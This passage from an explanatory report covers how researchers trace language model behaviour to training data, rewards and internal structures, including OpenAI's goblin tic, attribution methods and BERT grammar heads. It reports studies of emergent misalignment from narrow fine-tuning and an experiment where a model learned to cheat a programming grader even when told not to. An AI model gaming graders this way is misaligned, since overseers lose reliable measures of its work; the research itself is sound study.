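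Language models have far more than three training examples, but applying the formula to them raises other problems. The formula works best when the loss has a single lowest point that training has reached, as it does for the mean. A neural network's loss has many low points, and a new training run may end at a different one. One developer of self-driving cars pointed out in an interview that training the same model several times on the same data can give different results. Removing one document may change the model less than this random variation does.

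In *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) therefore treat the effects of removing a document and of slightly changing its weight as separate questions, and warn against using an estimate of one to answer the other.

The method also takes a great deal of computation. The Hessian has a row and a column for every parameter, so for a model with 7 billion parameters it would have 49 billion billion entries. Researchers use compressed approximations, but they still need the gradient for every training example they want to score. Kowal and colleagues needed 1,161 seconds to score 1,000 examples, not counting the time to compute the inverse Hessian. At that speed, scoring OLMo's 3.2 billion documents for a single question would take more than a century. More hardware would shorten this, but probably not to the few seconds OLMoTrace needs.

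### Checking the estimates by retraining

The most direct way to test an attribution method is to remove the examples it picks, retrain the model and see what changes. Two projects from 2026 did this on a small scale.

*Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) introduces DABGO, a method that estimates how much each training example influenced an output by training the model further on that output. DABGO makes two copies of the model and trains each for ten steps, one to make the output more likely and the other to make it less likely. It then measures each copy's loss on every training example and gives a high score to examples where the two losses differ greatly. The method assumes that influence is roughly mutual, so that if training on the output strongly changes the model's loss on an example, training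 on that example also had a strong effect on the output.

The researchers trained one small model on Wikipedia abstracts, to study facts, and another on old books from Project Gutenberg, to study style. Their main test gave a model one extra training step on the examples that a method had picked, and measured by what percentage the probability of the output changed:

| Method | Wikipedia, top example | Wikipedia, top 20 | Books, top example | Books, top 20 |
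|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 1.6 | 8.9 | 42.9 | 42.8 |
| BM25 (shared words) | 159.1 | 68.3 | 75.7 | 104.4 |
| Gecko (similar meaning) | 43.5 | 14.5 | 127.5 | 258.5 |
| DABGO | 133.8 | 76.7 | 98.3 | 470.7 |

BM25, the formula OLMoTrace uses to rank its documents, found the most influential single example for the Wikipedia model. This somewhat supports the heuristic that shared words indicate influence, at least for facts. BM25 did much worse for style. A model can learn to write like a Victorian novelist from a passage that shares few unusual words with its output.

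This test is a substitute for removing examples, since it trains the model further on them instead. It also counts a change in either direction, so an example that made the output *less* likely could score just as well. The researchers therefore checked the test on four outputs of the book model by removing the top 20, 50 or 100 examples, at most 0.6% of the data, and training a new model from scratch each time. The new models gave the original output the lowest probability when the removed examples were the ones DABGO had selected.

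This is good evidence, but it comes from four outputs and a training set of 2 million tokens, about two million times smaller than OLMo's. DABGO also has to go through the entire training data twice for every output it explains, which Berdoz and colleagues consider impractical for large commercial models.

Kowal and colleagues worked with larger models but repeated only *fine-tuning*, a shorter round of training that adapts an existing model with a small dataset. They studied emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on one narrow kind of bad example, such as insecure code, makes a model behave badly on unrelated topics.

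The researchers suspected that ordinary influence functions are too sensitive to the wording of a single output. In one case, a fine-tuned model answered a question about revenge by recommending a black-market weapon, and also mentioned identity checks and free speech laws. The influence function picked out training examples about legal terms, tax relief and cooking. The researchers' alternative, Concept Influence, replaces the output in the formula with a direction in the model's internal activity that represents a trait such as "evil". It picked out examples about crime, conspiracy theories and historical oppression.

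To test this, they fine-tuned two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on datasets in which half the examples were harmful. They then removed the highest-scoring examples, repeated the fine-tuning, and had a language model rate how evil the new models' answers were. Removing these examples made the models substantially less evil, and the effect was larger with Concept Influence scores than with scores from ordinary influence functions. Training only on the highest-scoring 10–20% of examples could make a model worse than training on the full dataset.

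Simpler methods sometimes did as well. The fastest measures only how strongly a training example activates the trait, and takes about a twentieth of the time. It sometimes failed completely when the harmful examples were wrong answers to maths problems, but it gave the best results on a real set of conversations with an AI assistant. Fine-tuning on the whole set raised the model's score for following instructions from 38 to 67, and its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Fine-tuning on only the 5% of examples that the fastest method judged safest gave the same instruction-following score, with an evil score of 0.8.

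These experiments show that attribution can find the fine-tuning data that cause a behavior. They explain why a model tends to give harmful answers, which is closer to a global explanation than to an explanation of one sentence. They also do not identify which documents from pretraining, the much larger first round of training, gave the model the knowledge it used in its answer.

### Similar text, and methods that disagree

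Other tools look for training documents that are similar in meaning, even if the wording differs. *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (2026) describes one for OLMo. It represents the meaning of the user's prompt as a list of numbers and retrieves the training documents with the closest lists. The tool presents these documents as possible influences on the answer. But the search uses only the prompt, so it would return the same documents if the model had given the opposite answer. The documents may show what material the model had on a topic, but they can't explain why the model gave one answer rather than another.

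In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) built a model to be interpretable from the start. Their company, Guide Labs, created a system that labels training text with more than 33,000 concepts, and trained the model, Steerling-8B, to make its predictions partly through such concepts. By design, the model's score for each possible next word is an exact sum of separate contributions, so users can see how much a concept contributed to that score. They can also strengthen or weaken a concept and see how the output changes.

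The link from an output to the training data is looser because it relies on retrieving similar training text. Turning down a concept inside the model can show that the concept mattered for an answer, but not that a particular document did, since the model may have learned the concept from many other documents.

If all these methods found the documents that caused an output, they should largely agree. Schoenegger and Roth (2026) tested whether they do in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, comparing 12 methods of four kinds. The methods were based on gradients, the model's internal states, shared words, or similarity of meaning as judged by a separate model. Schoenegger and Roth fine-tuned seven language models on five tasks each and scored 1,000 random documents in every case.

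Methods of different kinds agreed very little. In one test, the researchers used one method's scores to predict which of two documents another method would rank higher, a task where guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only when both methods were of the same kind. When the kinds differed, it exceeded 65% only when one method used shared words and the other used similarity of meaning. Rankings based on gradients had almost no correlation with rankings based on similarity of meaning.

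Shared words were often misleading because many training examples began with the same standard instructions. Methods based on gradients or meaning more often grouped examples that called for the same type of response. But some oddly grouped refusals of dangerous requests with statements about when the model's knowledge ends, perhaps because the model declines to answer in both cases.

Schoenegger and Roth measured only agreement between methods, and two methods could agree perfectly but both be wrong. They didn't remove documents and retrain the model, so their results can't show which methods are right. But a user who gets a list of documents from a tool based on shared words can't assume that an influence function would produce a similar list.

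### Outputs that depend on very many documents

Even a perfect estimate of one document's influence might explain nothing. Suppose the invented bank fitted its loan formula to 100,000 loans from the financial crisis. If it removed one loan and fitted the formula again, the weight on missed payments would still be almost exactly −3, so each loan has an influence of nearly zero. But replacing all of them with newer loans would change the weight to −1, so the crisis loans explain the weight as a group, although no single loan does.

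Repetition causes the same problem in language models. Liu and colleagues note that many documents appear more than ten times in OLMo's pretraining data. If fifty copies of a page include the Space Needle's opening date, removing any one probably won't change the model's output, but removing all fifty might. A method that tests the effect of one document at a time can therefore give the lowest scores to the sources of the facts a model reproduces most reliably. OLMoTrace would find the copies but show at most ten for each matching phrase.

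Adding up individual documents' scores doesn't solve this, because the sum can differ from the effect of removing the documents together. Matlin and colleagues describe an experiment by Zachary Coalson and others, who looked for the training documents that made a small language model produce toxic text. Removing the most influential 10% of documents reduced toxicity by no more than 10%. Removing half of all documents reduced it by 33%, but made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text.

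Much of the influence came from common words, or from odd words in otherwise harmless text, so whole documents were the wrong unit. When the researchers instead selected about 2% of the tokens and discouraged the model from learning them, toxicity fell to between a quarter and a tenth of its earlier level, and the model stayed about as fluent. They tested this by pretraining models with up to a billion parameters, which gives strong evidence that the selected tokens mattered. But a list of 20 million tokens scattered among a billion would be useless to a user as an explanation.

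The documents with the most influence may also look irrelevant. Matlin and colleagues report that studies of factual answers have found influential texts that never state the fact. For example, articles about other towers in Seattle might make a model more likely to name that city when someone asks about the Space Needle. Some habits come from the rewards that developers use in later training, so there may be no document to trace them to.

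### Whether the explanations help people

There is little evidence on this, and most of it is about what people want. In *Exploring Practitioner Perspectives On Training Data Attribution Explanations*, Nguyen, Kortukov and colleagues (2023) interviewed ten people who work with machine learning in areas such as healthcare and recruitment, four of them users and six developers. None had heard of training data attribution.

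The users liked the idea but mainly wanted help with their work. Those who used chatbots hoped for examples that would add information or teach them to ask better questions. A doctor wanted to see similar cases to judge how far to trust a prediction, but called looking into the training data "a luxury" that there was hardly any time for.

The developers were more interested, because they spend much of their time finding and fixing problems in data. One doubted that a single example from a large dataset would be informative and wanted to know which collection of data was responsible. This fits the loan example, where the useful answer is "the crisis years".

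Nguyen, Bertram and colleagues (2024) surveyed 31 developers in a follow-up, *Towards User-Focused Research in Training Data Attribution for Human-Centered Explainable AI*. Each developer tried a mock-up tool for investigating mistakes by two models, one that identified birds and one that scored applicants for credit. They could choose to see between one and ten training examples. About 64% of their choices were for ten, and some developers might have wanted more. Nobody chose one or two.

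They disagreed about what should make an example relevant. In 38% of cases they wanted to know what would happen if the tool removed the examples, in 39% if it gave them more weight, and in 23% if it changed their labels. These differences could easily be due to chance. Their choices often depended on what they already suspected was wrong. For instance, a list of examples to delete doesn't help someone who thinks the data contain too few birds of one species.

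So none of the 31 developers asked for leave-one-out attribution. But the survey only recorded preferences and didn't test whether the examples helped anyone find the real cause of a mistake.

Liu and colleagues measured OLMoTrace's speed and the relevance of its documents, but not what users conclude from those documents. In the studies of loan explanations, people assumed that the factors in a counterfactual were the most important ones. Users of OLMoTrace could similarly assume that a highlighted sentence is true, or that the first document is its source. Researchers could test this by showing people true and false answers, some with matching documents and some without. If people believed false answers more often when the answers had matching documents, the tool would need a clearer warning.

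### Models with closed training data

All of these methods need access to the training data, and influence functions also need the model's parameters. OLMo's developers publish both, but companies often keep their language models' training data secret. Outsiders can still search the web for the words of an answer. A feature in Google's Gemini app compares parts of an answer with current search results, which can help users check a fact. But a page that supports the answer may not have been in the training data, for example because it is newer than the model.

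A company could run OLMoTrace on its secret training data and show users only short extracts. But Liu and colleagues warn that the tool makes it easier to find copyrighted, private or toxic material in a training set, and the company might face lawsuits over what its users find.

If a company did offer such explanations, users would have to trust it, much as loan applicants have to trust a lender's record of a human review. The company could leave certain sources out of the search, and it could choose the attribution method. Schoenegger and Roth warn that someone acting in bad faith might try several methods and report the one that supports their claim. A newspaper that suspected a model had learned from its articles could get a list of other documents that really were in the training data, but it could not find out what a different method would have shown.

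## How OpenAI traced its models' talk of goblins to a training reward

A language model can also pick up habits from its training rewards. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models began to fill their metaphors with goblins, gremlins and other creatures. Between November 2025 and April 2026, OpenAI's staff traced the habit from users' conversations back to a score they had used in training.

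### Counting goblins

OpenAI began investigating after users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar following the launch of GPT-5.1. No drop in test results had pointed to a fault, and a "little goblin" in one answer looks like a harmless joke. When OpenAI checked for verbal tics, a safety researcher who had come across a few goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to include those words. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

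The counts shifted the question from a local one, about single answers, to a global one, about the models' overall behavior, but they didn't explain the habit. OpenAI gives only percentage increases, so "goblin" might have gone from 4 answers in a million to 11, or from 4 in a thousand to 11. The company didn't find the figures especially alarming at the time.

### The Nerdy personality

Staff and users noticed an even bigger rise in mentions of goblins with GPT-5.4. This time OpenAI looked at which users were seeing them. ChatGPT let people choose a personality, and each choice added a *system prompt*, text the model receives before the user's message. The prompt for the "Nerdy" personality told the model to be an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor", to undercut pretension with playful language and to enjoy the world's strangeness.

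Nerdy produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". To compare the rates, we divide each group's share of the mentions by its share of the responses:

- Nerdy: 66.7 ÷ 2.5 = 26.7
- all other responses: 33.3 ÷ 97.5 = 0.342

There were about 78 times as many mentions per response with Nerdy as without it (26.7 ÷ 0.342). OpenAI reasoned that a general internet trend would have spread more evenly.

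To find this pattern, staff had to link answers to the personality each user had selected, which is decision provenance added up over a huge number of answers. The pattern led them to a system prompt that asked for playful language. Because the system prompt is part of the input, they could give an output explanation for many of the goblin mentions, which was that the model was following this request. But a third of the mentions came from answers without that prompt.

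The ratio of 78 also makes the first count harder to interpret. Suppose nobody had used Nerdy before GPT-5.1 and 2.5% of responses used it afterwards. For every 100 mentions before, there would be 97.5 + 2.5 × 78 = 292.5 after, a rise of 193% even if the model hadn't changed. This is only a possibility, because OpenAI doesn't report how popular Nerdy was in November and the ratio comes from a later period. Greater use of Nerdy also couldn't explain why goblins became more common in answers without the prompt.

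### What the reward favoured

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes two kinds of training that matter here. In *supervised fine-tuning*, a model learns to imitate good answers written by people or by existing models. In *reinforcement learning*, the model writes its own answers, reward signals score them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

OpenAI's staff used Codex, the company's coding tool, to examine answers that the model had written during reinforcement learning. For the same task, they compared the scores of answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with those of answers that didn't. The reward signal designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It tended to score answers with either word higher in 76.2% of the audited datasets.

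At this point the investigation had reached training provenance. OpenAI doesn't report how much higher the scores were, but even a small preference can have a large effect if training repeats it. If 1 answer in 1,000 mentions a goblin and each round of training makes such answers 10% more common, there will be nearly 7 in 1,000 after 20 rounds. (These numbers are invented.)

The developers had applied this reward only when the model had the Nerdy prompt, so they still needed to know why the model also mentioned goblins without it. They tracked mentions over the course of training, with and without the prompt, and found that both rates rose by nearly the same proportion. The same parameters produce both kinds of answer, so an adjustment that makes goblins more likely after one prompt can make them more likely after others, an effect OpenAI calls transfer.

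The habit could also spread through training data. The reward favours playful answers, some of which contain goblins, so the model learns to mention goblins more often. Developers then collect some of the model's answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning, and a model trained to imitate those examples mentions goblins even more. OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for its next model, GPT-5.5, and found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It also identified mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as verbal tics, but found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

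A behavior's origins in training can therefore go back through more than one model. Someone who found a mention of goblins in the fine-tuning data would need to know which model wrote that example and which rewards had shaped that model.

### Why GPT-5.5 still had the habit

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions of goblins fell in GPT-5.4 Thinking. GPT-5.5 never launched with the personality, yet it mentioned them more often than GPT-5.4 did, even when Nerdy answers were excluded. OpenAI had started training GPT-5.5 before its staff found the cause. Removing the personality's prompt couldn't undo what a model had already learned from its data or prevent it from learning more.

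The company ended up with four remedies, which act at different points:

| Remedy | What it changes | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Retire Nerdy | The prompts that users can choose | A third of the mentions came from other answers |
| Forbid talk of creatures in Codex | The prompt in one product | The habit remains in the model |
| Remove the reward | Later training | The habit can return through old model-written examples |
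| Filter creature words from the data | Later training | Developers must know which words to look for |

The quickest fix was an instruction in Codex. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction, which bans mentioning goblins, pigeons and other creatures unless "absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query". OpenAI also published a command that removes the instruction, for users who want the model to talk about goblins again.

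The instruction did not help people using ChatGPT itself. TidBITS's *ChatGPT’s Goblin Obsession Evades OpenAI’s Fixes* (2026) describes a long conversation about a presentation that took place a few days after OpenAI's account. In it, ChatGPT wrote "The spreadsheet goblin is still a goblin" and several similar lines. The writer added a ban on goblins to his own settings.

Instructions may also only partly suppress behavior learned in training. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small model that originally accepted none of the harmful requests in their test. After fine-tuning, it accepted all of them. A system prompt telling it to refuse such requests reduced the acceptance rate to 26.2%.

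A year earlier, in April 2025, OpenAI had used a simpler remedy when an update made GPT-4o too eager to please. It restored the previous version within days. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes had combined to cause the problem. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably weakened the main reward that had kept flattery in check. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, so auditing one reward at a time might have missed the fault. The goblins had accumulated over several models, so going back to a version from before GPT-5.1 would have meant giving up months of improvements to remove a verbal tic.

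### Correlation and intervention

Because retiring Nerdy was an intervention, the fall in goblin mentions that followed is good evidence that the prompt produced many of them. The evidence for the earlier links in the causal chain is mostly observational. OpenAI doesn't report training a model without the Nerdy reward to see whether the habit still developed. It also removed the reward and filtered the data together, so even if a later model never mentioned goblins, that wouldn't show which change mattered more.

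The evidence that the reward caused the goblin talk is still strong, because reinforcement learning is designed to make high-scoring answers more common and the audit measured the scores directly. It is less clear that the creatures themselves raised the scores. Answers with goblins were probably more playful in other ways too, and the reward may have favoured the playfulness and made goblins more common only as a side effect. OpenAI could test this by replacing "the little goblin in your code" with "the little problem in your code", leaving everything else unchanged, and scoring both versions.

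The evidence for transfer has a similar weakness. Mentions of goblins with and without the prompt could have risen together because of a third cause, such as another reward that favoured a chatty style, or goblins already in the fine-tuning data.

The parallel rise also limits what the reward can explain. If mentions per 10,000 answers rose from 78 to 780 with the prompt and from 1 to 10 without it, both rose tenfold, but mentions were already 78 times as common with the prompt at the start. So if both rates really did rise in about the same proportion throughout, this stretch of training made goblins more common in all answers, but the relative gap between Nerdy and other answers must have come from the prompt or some earlier training.

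Zhao and colleagues ran the kind of experiment that OpenAI's account lacks, on small open models. They fine-tuned the models on answers that all mentioned goblins. One of their training prompts was the opening line of the Nerdy prompt. This table shows how often goblins appeared afterwards, depending on whether the researchers had trained the model with a persona prompt, with no system prompt, or first without and then with one:

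| Goblin training | Mentions with the persona prompt | Mentions with other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| With a persona prompt only | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| With no system prompt only | 40.2% | 46.4% |
| No system prompt, then a persona prompt | 72.8% | 68.0% |

Training with a persona prompt alone barely spread the habit, which suggests that transfer is not automatic. But after earlier goblin training without a prompt, the same persona training raised goblin mentions elsewhere from 46.4% to 68.0%. This fits OpenAI's account of a feedback loop. If goblins had already entered the ordinary fine-tuning data, rewarding them under the Nerdy persona could have spread them much further than it would have in a fresh model.

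The experiment used imitation rather than rewards, though. In a separate test with reinforcement learning, Zhao and colleagues trained a model on programming problems with a grader that it could cheat. They used a single prompt, which addressed the model as an expert programmer. After training, the model cheated in 49.8% of its answers with that prompt, 41.8% with no system prompt, and 53.6% even with a prompt that told it not to. So behaviour that a model learns through rewards under one prompt can spread to others, but cheating a grader increases reward far more reliably than mentioning a goblin does, and it may spread more easily.

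Their work also suggests a fifth remedy, which is to penalize the model during training for changing how it answers without a system prompt. In one model trained to mention goblins under a general-purpose prompt, the penalty cut the rate of mentions under other prompts from 39.4% to 4.5%, while the rate under the training prompt stayed at about 60%. Unlike a filter, the penalty doesn't require developers to know in advance that goblins will be the problem.

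### Goblins before the reward

OpenAI doesn't explain why a reward for nerdiness favoured creatures. The most likely reason is that a person or model scoring answers for playfulness and a taste for strangeness will tend to favour those that mention goblins. OpenAI doesn't specify whether a person or a model did the scoring. Before OpenAI published its account, the writer Scott Alexander guessed that a couple of human raters were fond of this style and that training had exaggerated their preference.

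The models had used these words earlier. For her blog post *The Gremlins and Goblins in ChatGPT* (2026), the linguist Ace Linguist searched her own chats and found the first "gremlin" in November 2024, with GPT-4o, and the first "goblin" in March 2025. She connects the words with slang from Tumblr, where people call themselves "gremlins" or "art goblins", and notes that OpenAI reportedly made a deal for Tumblr's data in 2024. She doesn't know whether the data reached the models in time, so the connection with Tumblr is a guess.

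Some readers suggested another source for the goblins, the software developer Simon Willison's nickname for GPT-5. He began calling it his "Research Goblin" in September 2025, as he explains in *GPT-5 Thinking in ChatGPT (aka Research Goblin) is shockingly good at search*, but the linguist's first goblin example came months before that.

OpenAI concedes that the habit may have started before GPT-5.1, but this barely weakens its account. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a model already writes at least occasionally, so we should expect some mentions of goblins before the reward took effect. The older examples show that the reward explains why the mentions increased, but not how they began. The account would have a bigger problem if mentions had already been rising just as fast before anyone trained a model to be Nerdy. Outsiders can't check whether they were, because OpenAI doesn't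 say when that training began and gives no counts from before it.

### One sentence about a spreadsheet

If the TidBITS writer had asked why ChatGPT mentioned a "spreadsheet goblin", a feature attribution might have pointed to the word "spreadsheet" and the casual tone of the conversation. A counterfactual explanation might have been that a more formal question would have produced no goblin. That would fit the experience of Ace Linguist, who never saw the creatures in Codex, where she always wrote in an authoritative voice. Both explanations could be accurate, and the second would help a user who wanted to avoid goblins.

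Neither would have revealed that anything was wrong with the model, because no one could learn from a single sentence that goblins were becoming more common. Training data attribution might have found goblin examples in the fine-tuning data, but not the reward. Even once the staff knew about the reward, they couldn't say that it caused this particular mention of a goblin, since GPT-4o had produced a few before the rise began. They could say only that the reward probably made such sentences much more likely.

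### What outsiders could find out

People outside OpenAI got about as far as the first step. Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, counted creature words in its traffic and confirmed that newer GPT models used them more. The Codex instruction was public, so anyone could see that OpenAI was trying to suppress the habit.

Finding the cause was harder. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, a blog post published just before OpenAI's account, describes an hour of tests on five GPT models. GPT-5.5 answered "giraffe" all ten times it was asked for a creature beginning with G, and it never mentioned goblins when asked ten times what it would like to discuss about fantasy and adventure. The tester concluded that the evidence went against a training artefact and leaned towards an effect of using the models for coding.

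The tests were too small and too unlike the conversations in which goblins had appeared. Even if 1 answer in 100 mentioned a goblin, ten tries would produce no mention about 90% of the time. While the Nerdy personality was still available, an outsider could have run a better test by asking the same questions with and without it, and a 78-fold difference would have been hard to miss. But OpenAI had already withdrawn Nerdy by the time the habit became famous.

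Outsiders could not have identified the reward by testing the models. Alexander's guess came close, but other people were just as confident that the goblins came from programmers' slang, and nobody could choose between these guesses without the training records. Outsiders also have to trust OpenAI's account of those records. The company had little reason to hide an embarrassing but harmless mistake, but it would have more reason to hide a reward that had taught its models something dangerous.

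*‘Be Transparent Only If Asked’* (Pearl, 2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI promised to publish reports of misbehaviour sooner, even if it had not fully explained or fixed the problem. In one of the first six incidents, a model made up a citation. Outsiders can learn from such reports what to look for, but they need more to check an explanation. To check the one for the goblins, an independent auditor could repeat the main comparison with only the stored answers and their reward scores, which OpenAI could provide without handing over the model.

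## A grammar pattern in BERT, studied during training

OpenAI's staff could trace the goblin habit to a reward partly because it appeared in the models' answers. Training also produces structures inside a model that users never see. One of the best-studied is in BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. BERT was trained to predict hidden tokens, about 15% of each text, from the words on both sides.

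The standard version of BERT has 12 layers with 12 *attention heads* each. For each word, a head distributes weight across the words in the text, and the words with the most weight contribute most to its output. Heads acquire their functions during training. In 2019, Kevin Clark and colleagues found that some heads match particular grammatical relations. When BERT has to fill in "builds" in a sentence about a bird that builds nests, one head puts its largest weight on the subject, "bird", and another on the object, "nests". The same year, Elena Voita and colleagues found that removing heads like these damaged a model more than removing others.

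Both findings came from models that had finished training. They suggest that BERT uses these heads to handle grammar, but they also allow other interpretations.

### Chins, tailbones and webbed feet

The pattern could be a side effect of training and do nothing for the model's predictions. Biologists call such a trait a spandrel, and the human chin may be one.

It could also be a leftover, like the human tailbone. Suppose a head adds 5 to some score early in training. The model later learns a better method, and another part learns to subtract the unwanted 5. If a researcher then removes the head, the score will be 5 too low and the model will perform worse, even though the head was no longer doing anything useful.

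Removal tests can also mislead in the other direction. A structure may be unimportant in the finished model but have been necessary to produce it. In *The Parable of the Prinia's Egg*, Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models develop, compares this to an animal that evolved webbing for gliding before it had wings.

Some neurons in image classifiers are somewhat like the tailbone. They respond strongly to a single category, such as cats. Saphra explains in Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025) that models performed better when researchers stopped these neurons from developing, even though they look essential.

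There was another reason to doubt the BERT pattern. Across 25 copies of BERT trained from different random starting points, those with a clearer pattern weren't better at grammar. (The paper reports R² values of −317 and −2,821 for this and a similar comparison. An ordinary straight-line fit can't produce such values, so the scatter plots are better evidence than the statistics.)

### Training BERT without the pattern

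The founding experiment on this question is by Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*. They trained BERT from three random starting points, saved checkpoints along the way, and measured three things at each:

- the loss on the hidden words, where lower is better
- the match between attention and grammar, meaning how often the best head for each relation linked a word to its correct grammatical partner
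- accuracy on 67,000 pairs of sentences, such as "These patients do respect themselves" and the same sentence with "himself", where the model should find the correct sentence more likely

After about 20,000 training steps, the match with grammar rose sharply and the loss began to fall steeply. The match then levelled off, and accuracy on the sentence pairs jumped right after. All three runs followed this order.

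The order suggests that the pattern led to the grammatical ability, but something else could have caused both. The researchers therefore changed what the model was trained to minimise:

new loss = ordinary loss + λ × attention between grammatically linked words

For each linked pair, the added term counts the largest weight that any head gives the link. A positive λ penalises the pattern and a negative λ rewards it. They tried both throughout training, and also tried penalising the pattern for only the first few thousand steps. The table shows the ordinary loss and the accuracy on sentence pairs, where guessing would score 50%:

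| Training | Loss, 100,000 steps | Grammar, 100,000 steps | Loss, 300,000 steps | Grammar, 300,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.77 | 74% | 1.55 | 75% |
| Pattern rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 74% | 2.17 | 77% |
| Pattern suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 67% | 1.76 | 62% |
| Pattern suppressed for 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% | 1.55 | 76% |

When the pattern was suppressed throughout training, the jump in grammatical ability never came. The paper calls the pattern necessary for that ability, which is a little too strong. The model still scored 62%, which is better than guessing, so it must have handled some grammar in another way. Rewarding the pattern made the jump come earlier, but the model ended up much worse at predicting words.

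With the grammar pattern suppressed, the loss started to drop at about 6,000 steps, apparently because the model was learning to use words from further away. When the researchers lifted the penalty at 3,000 steps, before this change, the pattern appeared sooner and more strongly than usual. The resulting model was slightly ahead at 100,000 steps, but the advantage had gone by 300,000. Lifting the penalty during the change produced the worst models, and after longer suppression the pattern never spiked as it usually does.

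These findings required studying BERT during training. Removing a head from a finished model only tests whether that model works without it. Suppressing the pattern during training showed that the model mostly couldn't learn the same grammar another way within 300,000 steps. The two ways of predicting words also competed during training, but this could not be seen at the end, when the ordinary model and the one in which the pattern was briefly suppressed had the same loss.

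The main weakness is that the penalty, besides stopping heads from specialising, discourages every head from linking a verb to its subject. Grammatical ability might have suffered simply because the model couldn't easily combine those words. Chen and colleagues accept that a closely related structure could matter instead. Their account is supported by the finding that whenever they shifted the timing of the pattern, the jump in grammatical ability still came after it.

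### Later work on the same pattern

In *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, Aoyama and Wilcox (2025) found the same sequence in GPT-2 and Pythia models, which predict the next word instead of a hidden one. They wanted to know why the match between a language model's predictions and human reading times improves early in training, then levels off or gets worse. In three of their four reading datasets, the turning point came at about the time specialised heads formed.

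If those heads caused the decline, switching them off should have reversed it. Switching off one head at a time helped in some models but not in others. But discouraging the heads from forming during training reduced the decline. Aoyama and Wilcox conclude that the heads' formation changed what the model learned afterwards. Searching the finished model for the parts responsible would probably have missed this explanation.

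The pattern's sudden appearance may also depend less on training time than it seems to. In ordinary training, a model that has trained for longer has also seen more text. Catteau, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026), in *Attention Head Specialization*, separated the two by training small BERT models on fixed datasets of different sizes and taking each model at its best checkpoint. The pattern emerged sharply once the dataset was large enough. So it may have appeared at step 20,000 partly because the model had by then seen enough sentences. They also proved a similar sharp threshold in a much simpler mathematical model, though the proof relies on an assumption that they support with simulations.

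### "Interpretability creationism"

Saphra, who worked on the BERT experiment, made the general argument a few months earlier in *Interpretability Creationism* (The Gradient, 2023). Europeans once believed that a bird with a cuckoo's egg in its nest was a generous host, and only the cuckoo's evolutionary history showed that the bird was being cheated. She thinks researchers who look only at a finished model are prone to similar stories, in which every structure they find has a purpose. She proposes repeating the analysis on several checkpoints to see whether the story still makes sense.

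She gives an example from her own research, in which her team trained text classifiers many times and found that they fell into distinct clusters that handled unfamiliar text differently. The clusters seemed to reflect different strategies, but one might have consisted of slower runs that would eventually join the other. Checkpoints showed that models near the centre of a cluster settled more firmly into it, although some others did move to the better cluster.

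Saphra concedes that some claims need no training history, such as the claim that a certain neuron activates when a certain property is present. Similarly, people knew that eyes see long before they knew about evolution. Saphra also concedes that watching a model train can't establish a cause without an intervention. The penalty in the BERT experiment was needed as that intervention, because the checkpoints alone showed only the order of events.

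### Predicting, intervening and designing

In *Position*, a conference paper co-written with Saphra, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) use this argument to propose a research programme for the field. They object to the common practice of correcting models after training without asking why a fault developed. For example, when the image generator DALL-E 2 produced mostly white men for prompts like "CEO", OpenAI quietly added words such as "Black" or "female" to users' prompts, but the model itself remained biased.

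They propose three abilities as signs of progress. Researchers should be able to *predict* a model's properties before training ends, *intervene* when training is going wrong, and eventually *design* training so that it reliably produces the properties they want. Developers can already predict the loss well from a model's size and computing budget, but design is much further off. Suppose a developer wants an image generator to show women in each profession in the proportions given by labour statistics. Matching those proportions in the training images isn't enough, and Biderman and colleagues know of no training method that would produce the intended result.

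The BERT experiment is an example of intervention, but it required a penalty aimed at one known pattern, and researchers first had to discover that pattern in a finished model.

Biderman and colleagues consider the question "why did a model do X on Y input" useful to companies, for instance for compliance, but limited as science. That is fair if the aim is a general theory of training, but someone who was refused a loan cares about the single output.

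### Training text that speeds up a head

The BERT experiment linked an ability to a structure, but not to particular training text. In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) try to add the link to training text by adapting influence functions to estimate how a training example affects one internal part of a model instead of its output. They replace the output in the formula with a measure of what that part does, and consider only the part's own parameters.

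The researchers mostly studied *induction heads*, which help a model continue a repeated sequence. If "Mr Dursley" appeared earlier and the model has just read "Mr" again, an induction head makes "Dursley" more likely. The highest-scoring examples were full of repetition and included LaTeX and XML code and strings of meaningless characters.

To check the scores, they retrained four Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters over the period when these heads form. Removing the highest-scoring examples, at most 10% of the data, delayed the heads, and repeating them made the heads form sooner. Removing or repeating random examples had almost no effect. Adding artificial text with similar repetition also made the heads form sooner. Text based on the smallest model's results raised the largest model's induction score from 0.508 to 0.558, while text based on the largest model's own results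 raised it to 0.521.

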